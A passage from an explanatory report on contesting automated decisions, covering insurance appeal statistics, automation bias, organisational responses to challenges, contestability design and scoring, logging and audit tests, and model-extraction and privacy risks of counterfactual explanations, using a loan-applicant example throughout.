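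| Concept or argument model | A concept score, an argument or a rule | Immediate | None for one person's score; everyone for a shared rule | From none to more than 10 points | The final step, but not how the network produced the scores |
| Retrieval | A stored case or document | Immediate, unless saved readings or embeddings need rebuilding | Anyone whose search returns the same entry | About a tenth of the gap to ordinary training remained in SILO | The entry and a rerun, with access; not duplicates or traces in the weights |
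| Separate modules | A whole dataset | Immediate to remove, slow to retrain | Anyone whose input used the module | 3.7 points in FlexOlmo, or none with equal computation | That the module is gone, with access to the weights; not that its data is absent elsewhere |

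## What happens when people try to contest automated decisions?

A company can correct a record, a concept score or a stored case only after someone notices the error and objects. Most people who receive a refusal never object, even where objections often succeed. Some of the most complete figures come from American health insurance, where models influence some decisions and people make many others.

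### Few appeals, many reversals

For many treatments, doctors in the United States must ask the patient's insurer to approve the cost in advance, a step called *prior authorisation*. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of public Medicare. These insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed against only 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. The insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials under appeal, or about 380,000, while about 3.7 million denials stood.

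New federal rules have since made insurers publish more data. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and the federal marketplaces for individual policies. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the rate ranged from 2% to 25% between insurers. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers, in which patients won about half of their appeals, and nine in ten in some plans. The Bloomberg figure includes other kinds of insurance, so its difference from 80.7% doesn't show that appeals have become harder to win.

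These statistics do not separate denials by software from denials by staff. A class action filed in November 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to wrongly deny coverage. The company replies that the tool only advises the people who decide (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*). The appeal figures therefore cover a field in which some decisions rely on models, but they do not show how often appeals succeed when a model was involved in the denial.

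### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal, and 80% of those win. The bank corrects 80 refusals and leaves 920 in place. Perfect reviewers would help only 20 more people, while persuading another 100 people to appeal would help 80 more.

It is tempting to conclude from an 80% reversal rate that 80% of all refusals are wrong. But people choose whether to appeal, and those with a strong case may be more likely to do so. If a bank refuses 10,000 people, receives 1,000 appeals and reverses 800 refusals, both of the following accounts fit its figures, even if its reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

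| Who appeals | Wrong refusals | Appeals against wrong refusals | Appeals against correct refusals | Wrong refusals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten, whether the refusal was wrong or not | 8,000 | 800 | 200 | 7,200 |
| Everyone with a wrong refusal, and a few others | 800 | 800 | 200 | 0 |

The Medicare Advantage figures are just as inconclusive. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal deserved to fail, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The complaint against UnitedHealth put nH Predict's error rate at 90% because about nine in ten appeals succeeded. But according to the same complaint, roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the 90% describes a tiny and probably unusual group.

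A reversal doesn't always prove that the first decision was a mistake. If a doctor adds a missing test result on appeal, the insurer may have been right to refuse given the records it had. A low reversal rate doesn't show that the first decisions were right either, because reviewers who confirm every decision would also have a low rate.

Checking a random sample can reveal errors affecting people who would never have complained, whom appeal statistics leave out. The US Federal Trade Commission did this for credit files in a study it reported to Congress in 2012. Its researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their reports from the three large bureaus, and 26% found an error that might matter. After these people disputed the entries, the bureaus changed the reports of 21% of the whole sample, which moved about 5% of the sample into a better credit risk category. The study is old, and it examined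 the records that lenders use rather than any lender's model.

### Why people do not object

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each received a fictional letter from their city that accused them of illegal letting, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The letter mentioned an AI system, which the researchers based on one that Amsterdam had designed to prioritise reports from neighbours and rental platforms. Amsterdam had not put its system into use by January 2024, and nobody in the study was contesting a real decision.

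Every participant first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers showed them a list of the features that had raised the risk score, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the person who reported them was anonymous. The list didn't help. One participant said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed". A street code may accurately explain the score, but it isn't a breach of the rules and nobody can rebut it.

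Participants wanted to contest different things depending on their situation. Someone who had broken the rules would accept the warning if the city showed its evidence, and someone with a licence could present the licence. But someone who had never let their home would have to prove that something hadn't happened, and some participants wanted to question the system itself only in that situation. The loan applicant has the same problem. She can prove her salary with a payslip, but to prove that she doesn't owe $3,000 she needs a letter from a creditor she has never dealt with.

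Most participants had little use for technical detail about the model. Those who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in it, and many with a technical background were curious but unsure what they would do with it. Only people who had worked on fairness in AI expected to use facts about the model's development in an argument. Many of the 21 participants were engineers, lawyers or computer scientists, so the average person refused a loan would probably find it even less useful.

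Participants generally thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for their time. This may explain why some people don't appeal. A person who expects to spend ten hours disputing a small sum can reasonably give up, even if she is sure she would win.

People with fewer resources often need someone to help them contest a decision. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied people seeking free land and housing in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. Lawyers and non-profit staff helped them follow up applications and challenge refusals. These decisions did not involve algorithms, so replacing a model with a human official would not remove the barriers to contesting a decision.

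Offering an appeal can also improve a system's reputation without correcting many errors. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which explanations and appeal mechanisms made people regard automated decisions as fairer. The experiment did not measure whether appeals reached the right result.

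### Do human reviewers catch the model's errors?

Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study generally wanted a person to review their case because they thought software could not change its own output or deal with unclear situations. The legal right to human intervention rests on a similar hope, but it helps only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the model.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to below 50%.

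In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report better results from real work. Because of a software fault, an American child welfare hotline had shown its staff wrong risk scores for some calls. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. One likely reason is that they had other information, including what the caller had told them. A loan officer who sees only a score of 0.77 and a threshold of 0.80 has no other information to check the score against.

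Explanations are not a dependable remedy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that interrupted people, for example by making them commit to an answer before they saw the system's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but people liked them less. An officer who reads the creditor's letter before seeing the score should therefore be more likely to notice the error, although she may dislike the procedure.

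None of these experiments concerned appeals. A reviewer considering a specific objection may be more alert than a radiologist working through a series of scans. But the reviewer may also work for the organisation that made the decision and have a heavy workload.

Even a reviewer with little influence can be blamed for a bad decision. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the technology. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are sometimes valid, but they connect this one with researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone*, in which frontline staff are held responsible for a system they barely control.

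### How organisations respond to a challenge

To study what happens when disputes escalate, Pi and colleagues searched earlier research, news reports and a public database of AI incidents. They found 87 candidate cases and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. The challengers complained to companies and regulators, sued, protested or ran media campaigns.

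Many of these disputes have little to do with decisions about individuals. They include a copyright lawsuit, a campaign against a data centre and an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. The sample also consists of disputes that attracted public attention, so it can't show how often an ordinary complaint succeeds. It is more useful as a record of how organisations defend themselves:

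| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday argued that it only supplied screening software and that employers made the hiring decisions | A court let applicants sue it as the employers' agent, and the case continues |
| Playing down the harm | Arkansas officials pointed out that some people had gained hours of home care | Nearly half had lost hours, and the state replaced the system in 2019 |
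| Restricting challenges | The facial recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a firm based in New York | A court rejected the argument |
| Defending the algorithm | Britain's prime minister called the system for grading school exams "robust" | The government dropped it within days |
| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret | The claimants changed their argument and won a settlement |
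| Conceding slowly | Amazon appealed against a French fine of €32 million for intrusive monitoring of workers | It continued the disputed practices during the appeal |

Several of these defences failed, but they delayed the challengers. In Idaho, people with disabilities sued the state in 2012 over the formula that set their Medicaid care budgets. When the state refused to disclose the formula, their lawyers argued that nobody could fairly contest a cut without knowing how the state had calculated it. A settlement in 2017 required Idaho to replace the formula and improve appeal rights. In March 2025 a court found the state in contempt for its delays and appointed a special master to supervise the state's work, which was still unfinished in 2026.

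The Idaho argument could help the loan applicant too. She can argue that the bank never gave her a fair chance to show that the debt is not hers. She would then not have to prove that the bank's network is defective, which would take access and experts. Houston teachers also succeeded by arguing that they had no fair way to challenge the scores in their evaluations.

Without such an argument, lack of evidence can end a case early. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) found that access to evidence often determined whether a claim could proceed, and that many cases ended or settled before trial. A challenger who obtains documents must still turn them into proof that a court will accept, which may require reproducing the system's behaviour and finding an expert who does not depend on the AI industry. If the case settles, the next claimant may have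 to start again.

Upadhyay, Pruss and colleagues (2026) studied these barriers and the ways around them in *"It just requires so much more creativity"*. According to Pi and colleagues, Upadhyay's team proposes that challengers coordinate their freedom of information requests to build a record for later disputes. In a passage that Diakopoulos (2026) quotes in *Arguing with AI*, the team writes that success can depend on "situated knowledge and coalitions" to work out which information matters and how to get it. Coordinated requests suit disputes over public benefits but would do less for the loan applicant, because freedom of information laws generally cover government records and not a private bank's.

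### What groups can achieve

Fifteen of Pi and colleagues' 43 cases concern bias or the allocation of things such as benefits, jobs and grades, and most of these resemble the applicant's dispute. By their classification, the organisation abandoned the system in eight of the 15, but people received compensation or got back what they had lost in only four. They describe one of those four, a dispute over unpaid wages at McDonald's, as ongoing in their own summary. The number of abandoned systems may also be inflated, because some cases come from earlier research on discontinued algorithms.

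Abandoning or changing a system can help people who would never have appealed. In August 2020, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that British teachers had proposed. After protests and legal threats, the government restored the teachers' grades for everyone. If pupils had appealed individually, at the rate in the bank example, most of the wrong grades would have stood.

Groups can also contest a system before it makes any decisions. Missouri published a new Medicaid eligibility algorithm for review before using it. Legal aid organisations and an audit found systematic errors, and the state delayed the launch. It switched to the algorithm in October 2024, and fewer people lost coverage than early projections had suggested. Some of the advocates involved now share their methods through Upturn's *Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub*.

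Unions can negotiate or sue over how an employer uses a score. Houston's teachers' federation sued the school district in 2014 over a proprietary model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results. In the 2017 settlement, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not challenge them. This protected every teacher in the district, and no one had to prove that a particular score was wrong.

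Comparing cases can also reveal an error that no single case would show. Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study mostly wanted to settle their own cases first, but some suggested that people who had received the same letter could look for patterns in the system's mistakes. One said they would consider discrediting the AI only if others had received the letter too. Job applicants who say that Workday's software discriminated against them won preliminary approval in 2025 to sue as a nationwide group over age discrimination. A rejected applicant can rarely tell discrimination from bad luck without comparing thousands of applications to see whether older people fare worse.

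Regulators can demand records that a company would refuse to give a customer, and can punish the company. The Dutch fine against Uber, for example, followed joint complaints from drivers. But a regulator needs a way to enforce its decisions. European authorities fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024, and the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

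What is best for a group may not be best for each member. Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants while it resisted an audit of the whole system. A claimant who needs her home care back this month has good reason to accept an exception, even though it leaves the algorithm in place for everyone else. Public pressure can also end the use of a defensible system. New Zealand's health service stopped using a tool that took ethnicity into account when ranking patients for surgery, even though a review had found the tool ethically justifiable.

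Most of the successful challenges to benefits, grades and evaluations concerned scoring rules or statistical formulas. In Arkansas, once the claimants' lawyers obtained the details of the system, they could show that it ignored certain medical conditions. If the loan applicant's bank disclosed the same details, they would include hundreds of millions of weights, and no lawyer could find omissions by reading them. A group would instead have to test the model on many people's records, which would require the bank's cooperation or a court order.

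## How should a contestable system be built, tested and protected from abuse?

A group that wants to test a bank's model may need a court order because the bank never planned for outsiders to test it. Research on contestability by design is meant to prevent this. It has produced principles, checklists and a scoring scale, though researchers have tried few of them in real disputes.

### From a principle to a procedure

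Hirsch and colleagues proposed contestability as a design principle in 2017, while working on software that assessed psychotherapists. Such software makes mistakes that could damage a therapist's career, so they wanted people to be able to challenge a prediction before anyone acted on it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) recounts that the legal scholar Marco Almada extended the principle in 2019 to users and third parties, who should be able to "effectively seek human intervention". Almada also wanted people to be able to contest design choices before a system makes any decisions. At the bank, for example, a consumer group might have objected to accepting debts that a bureau had matched to customers by name alone.

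Alfrink and colleagues combined these and other proposals into five features of a system and six development practices. The features are built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. As a safeguard, for example, the bank's system could send a loan officer any refusal that depends on a single entry. The practices are setting limits before development, letting affected people argue with the developers, checking quality during development, checking it again after launch, reducing remaining risks (for instance by training staff), and oversight by third parties. Most of the papers they reviewed had not tested their proposals in practice, and neither had Alfrink and colleagues.

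Lyons and colleagues described a procedure for contesting decisions in 2021. An organisation first decides what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review applies. It then notifies the person of the decision and of her right to contest it, explains the decision, and gives her a way to start a review. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which concerns government systems, starts with the earlier choice of whether to automate.

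The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classified rights to contest in two ways. A *rule* fixes details such as deadlines in advance, while a *standard* grants the right and leaves the details to others. A *substantive* scheme specifies the grounds on which a person can win, while a *procedural* one specifies only how she can object. Combining these distinctions gives four models. Article 22 of the GDPR is close to a procedural standard. The American right to dispute a credit file is close to a substantive rule, with inaccuracy as the ground and usually 30 days to investigate. Kaminski and Urban drew on schemes already in use, including the American one for disputing credit card charges, so this part of the literature has the firmest basis in practice.

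Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate adds a way to argue about the merits of a decision. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, it lets a person contest a decision by referring to norms and justifications. The loan applicant could cite a norm that the bank counts only debts its customers owe. This works well if the bank has written down its norms, but it may have none about how to interpret payments to a pharmacy.

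### A score for contestability

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, turned such criteria into a number between 0 and 1, the Contestability Assessment Scale. An organisation answers questions about eight properties of its system, and the score is

CAS = Σ λₚ × (points for property p / maximum points)

where the weights λₚ add up to 1. They illustrate it with a bank that explains an opaque credit model with LIME, takes appeals online in English only and often needs more than 30 days to answer:

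| Property | Weight | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to challenges | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 7 of 10 | 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0.000 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 | 3 of 10 | 0.021 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 20 of 50 | 0.028 |

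Moreira and colleagues give the total as 0.44, but the contributions add up to 0.51. Their totals for two improved versions of the system, 0.62 and 0.85, should be 0.80 and 0.96.

The weights are a bigger problem. A system that can neither correct a decision nor improve over time gets no points for adaptivity, but this lowers its score by only 0.10. A bank could therefore score 0.90 with a system that never corrects a decision. The same paper's formal definition of contestability includes the success rate of challenges for the group that succeeds least often, but the questionnaire omits it. The scale can help a bank find gaps, such as offering appeals in only one language. It is less suitable for comparing banks, particularly because each bank would assess itself.

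### The loan applicant's appeal, step by step

Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people need evidence more than explanations. In 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. One researcher classified all the cases, and lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, so the figures don't establish that having evidence causes people to win. Stewart proposes giving people up to 50 test queries after an unfavourable decision, but nobody has tried this yet.

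Suppose the applicant's bank adopts the best of these ideas. It tells her in the refusal letter that software made the decision, that she scored 0.77 and needed 0.80, which credit bureau supplied data, and how to contest the result and by what date.

She then logs in and sees the exact version of her record that the network used, because the bureau may have changed the record since. The record has 2,000 entries, so the bank has already rerun the model without each entry in turn and sorted the entries by their effect on her score. A $3,000 debt collection she doesn't recognise is near the top.

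She uses one test query to remove the debt, and the score rises to 0.85. Under Stewart's criteria, a change that turns a refusal into an approval is grounds for an appeal. But the criteria mainly suit changes that shouldn't affect the decision, such as how an address is written. Removing a real debt would often raise a score too, so the bank can fairly ask for proof that the debt isn't hers.

She uploads the creditor's letter, which names another debtor, and the bank confirms it with the creditor. She could also add any relevant facts that the model has no input for, such as a new job. Lawfare recommends such a right for people who deal with government systems.

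The reviewer works in a separate appeals unit. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that companies have such a unit, and that people who want to take the matter further can go to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. The reviewer reads the letter before seeing the score, then decides whose debt it is, which a loan officer can do without understanding the network. The reviewer can reverse the refusal without asking the lending department, and gives the applicant written reasons.

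The bank then deletes the debt and updates everything that depended on it, from the bureau score to the embedding. It runs the corrected record on the version of the model that refused her. If the bank has since replaced that version, it should use the new one only from her next application on. Even if the new version gives her 0.79, she should get this loan on the original terms, because the refusal was wrong when the bank made it.

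Finally, the bank looks for other people with the same problem. If the bureau confused two customers with similar names, it may have confused others. The bank asks the bureau which entries it matched in the same way, reruns the affected decisions and writes to everyone whose result changes.

### What the bank has to log

None of this is possible if the bank keeps only the score. At the time of the decision, it should log:

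| What to log | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The record as the network read it, with the source and date of each entry | To find the false entry and its supplier |
| Total debt, bureau score and other calculated inputs | To see which of them included the entry |
| Versions of the network, the classifier and the software that prepares the record | To rerun the same system |
| The embedding | To check whether the bank used an outdated one |
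| The score, the threshold and any random settings | To confirm the result and the rule |
| For a language model, its instructions and the documents it retrieved | To see what text the model received |
| What staff saw and changed | To establish whether a person really decided |

The reviewer can check the log by running the logged record through the logged network. If the resulting embedding differs from the logged one, the log is incomplete or the bank used an embedding from an older record.

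Storing embeddings and old model versions is cheap. At four bytes per number, an embedding of 1,024 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes, so a million decisions need about 4 gigabytes. A network with 330 million weights takes about 1.3 gigabytes per version. If a bank rents its model, the supplier may withdraw the old version, so the contract should require the supplier to keep that version available for appeals.

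An organisation that keeps logs for a year gets full marks for retention on Moreira and colleagues' scale. Stewart proposes three years, and would presume in the applicant's favour if the bank has not kept the version of the model that refused her. Even three years may be too short, since the Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 for violations that dated back to 2018.

The log also has to keep the entry for the stranger's debt after the bank deletes it from the live record, because otherwise nobody could later find out why the bank refused her. The bank should restrict access to this copy, mark the entry as false and use it only for reviews.

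### Tests an auditor could run

An audit can find a problem without fixing it for anyone. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) notes that New York City's bias audit rules left remedies to other mechanisms, and cites a study that found Canada's federal AI register made systems visible but not contestable. Auditors should therefore also check whether people get corrections. The first two tests below come from the literature, and the other three are this report's suggestions.

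| Test | What the auditor measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Submit unusual test cases without warning | Whether the model treats test queries like real applications | Stewart |
| Pose as a customer who wants to use the test queries | Whether the organisation obstructs access | Stewart |
| Plant a known error in a record and ask for a correction | Whether and how fast the decision changes | New suggestion |
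| Plant one error in ten records and contest only one | How many of the other nine the bank finds | New suggestion |
| Rerun a random sample of logged decisions | How many embeddings and scores match the log | New suggestion |

Stewart's first test guards against a bank that behaves well only when it recognises a test, as carmakers did with emissions.

For the planted error, the auditor could invent 100 applicants whom the bank's model would approve, then add to each record a stranger's debt that leads to a refusal. The right result is therefore known in advance. The auditor contests each refusal with proof and checks every later stage. The results might be:

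| After 60 days | Applicants out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Bank has corrected the record | 90 |
| Bank has recomputed the embedding | 75 |
| Bank has reversed the refusal | 60 |

If the bank reported only the first figure, it would seem to have fixed 90% of the errors, although 40 applicants would still have no loan. With 100 cases, the 60% reversal rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The auditor should check again after six months, in case the debt collector's next report has restored the debt. A second group of invented applicants should dispute debts that are really theirs, because otherwise a bank that grants every appeal would get a perfect result.

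A regulator would have to authorise such a test, and the bank would have to keep the invented people out of real credit files and training data. As few staff as possible should know which applicants are invented, because staff who know may handle those appeals faster.

### Copying a model through its explanations

Access to explanations and test queries also helps people who want to copy a model. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, showed that an outsider can use counterfactuals to build an accurate copy from few queries. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, improved on this method. Their copies of small neural networks agreed with the originals on 94% to 99% of test cases across four datasets after 400 queries.

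Linear formulas are even easier to copy. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single counterfactual can reveal the whole rule if it is the closest one by straight-line distance. Suppose an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, in units of €10,000, applies to the bank that scores people at 0.4 × income − 0.8 × debt and approves scores of at least 0. Her counterfactual, the closest approved record, has an income of 3.2 and a debt of 1.6. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes, +0.2 and −0.4, have the same ratio as the weights. From that ratio and the approved record, she can work out that the bank approves anyone whose income is at least twice their debt.

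If the bank instead adds up the absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues do, an outsider may need one more query than there are inputs, which is 21 for a formula with 20 inputs. Honest applicants are no worse off under this method.

Query limits protect complicated models better than simple ones. Stewart calculates that 50 queries can explore less than 1% of the possible inputs, and concludes that nobody could reconstruct a high-dimensional model from them. But if a bank uses a linear formula with 49 inputs and returns exact scores, 50 suitable queries provide enough equations to solve for all 49 weights and the constant. The bank could instead return only "approved" or "refused", but then an applicant whose score rose from 0.77 to 0.79 without changing the decision would not learn that her correction had helped.

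The bank with the embedding is less exposed, because applicants can't see or choose the 1,024 numbers its classifier receives. Eight people with 50 queries each could pool 400 queries. Dissanayake and Dutta used that many, but on networks with only 30 hidden units. A network with hundreds of millions of weights would probably be much harder to copy.

Stewart suggests a further limit of 10 queries a month across all of a person's applications, to stop people pooling or repeating queries. This would undermine the main proposal, because the standard tests for discrimination alone take 10 to 15 queries, and someone refused by three lenders in one month would have about three queries for each. A better rule would exempt queries that only correct an entry the person has formally disputed.

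Copying a model can also help applicants. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that people could use a copy to estimate their chances before they apply, which matters where applying can itself lower a credit score.

### Revealing who was in the training data

Counterfactuals can also reveal whose data a company used for training. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) explains that training tends to push a model's boundary away from the examples it learns from. A person in the training data may therefore be further from her nearest counterfactual than someone who is not. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) studied this risk early on. A successful attack on a credit model could reveal that someone had borrowed from the bank.

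The measured privacy risk from counterfactuals is mostly small. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that needs only a collection of counterfactuals and a small sample of similar data. Given one person from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranked the first higher 49% to 53% of the time on three datasets. Guessing would give 50%. On the smallest dataset, COMPAS, with 6,172 people, it did so 60% to 69% of the time. Small lenders should therefore be more careful than large ones about releasing counterfactuals.

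A per-user limit does not prevent this attack, because the attacker can collect counterfactuals that the company gave to many people. Babaei and colleagues suggest differential privacy, but the noise it adds could make advice less exact, so an applicant who followed the advice might narrowly miss the threshold.

One tested method carries a more obvious risk because it presents a real person's record from the training data as the counterfactual. A bank can avoid such methods. The loan applicant's test query needs no counterfactual from the bank, because she writes the changed record herself.

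### Gaming the score and forging evidence

A loan applicant might use test queries to find changes that raise her score without making her more likely to repay. Stewart considers this risk manageable but offers no measurements, relying mainly on the precedent of housing tests. Since 1968, testers in the United States have submitted paired housing applications to detect discrimination, and the gaming that critics predicted did not follow. The comparison is imperfect because a loan applicant learns how many points each change is worth, while a housing tester learns whether race affected an answer.

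When someone reapplies, the bank can limit gaming by checking the facts that matter most, but honest applicants then have to supply more documents. For fraud detection, where criminals have most to gain from test queries, Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives, possibly after a delay. A customer whose card the bank has wrongly blocked would have to find a representative and wait.

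Forged evidence threatens the appeal process. Neither Stewart nor Moreira and colleagues estimate how common it is, so the bank has to choose its checks without knowing how much fraud they would prevent. Suppose 1,000 people submit creditors' letters, 20 of them forged, and automatic checks flag 90% of the forgeries but also 5% of the genuine letters. If the bank rejected every flagged letter, it would stop 18 forgeries and turn away 49 honest people. It should therefore contact the creditor when a letter is flagged, using contact details it has found itself, rather than reject the appeal.

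Confirming the debt directly with the creditor is safer but slower, and some creditors won't answer. The bank could set a deadline, after which it ignores the disputed debt unless someone proves that the applicant owes it. Similarly, American credit-reporting law requires bureaus to delete disputed information they cannot verify. A deadline would let a few dishonest borrowers hide real debts, but without one, honest applicants would suffer when creditors don't answer.

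### Can an AI system decide appeals?

A bank might want a language model to read the creditor's letter and decide the appeal in seconds. The law in the EU and the UK is an obstacle to full automation, because a person who contests an automated decision can demand human intervention. Alfrink and colleagues' review also includes a more basic objection, that contesting a decision requires people to exchange reasons why it is right, whereas software can only explain how it reached the result. Language models can now exchange reasons, but the ones they give may not be what led to their answers.

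The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can check decisions nobody has appealed. A bank could have one recheck every refusal and look for debts listed under another person's name. If human reviewers correct 80 of 1,000 wrong refusals because few people object, an AI reviewer that finds only 30% of the errors would correct 300.

AI review works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the original model. Running the same model again on the same false record would correct none of the 1,000 refusals. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as the creditor's letter, and should preferably be a model from another developer. Even then, the letter's wording may influence it too much, as the wording of corrections did in Shepard's tests.

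A reasonable compromise would be to let an AI system grant appeals but not reject them. It could reverse a refusal if the creditor has confirmed the error and the corrected score is above the threshold, and pass every other case to a person. Mistaken reversals would cost the bank money, so the bank should first test the system on planted errors and false objections, presenting the same evidence in several wordings. The person who handles the remaining cases should again read the evidence first.
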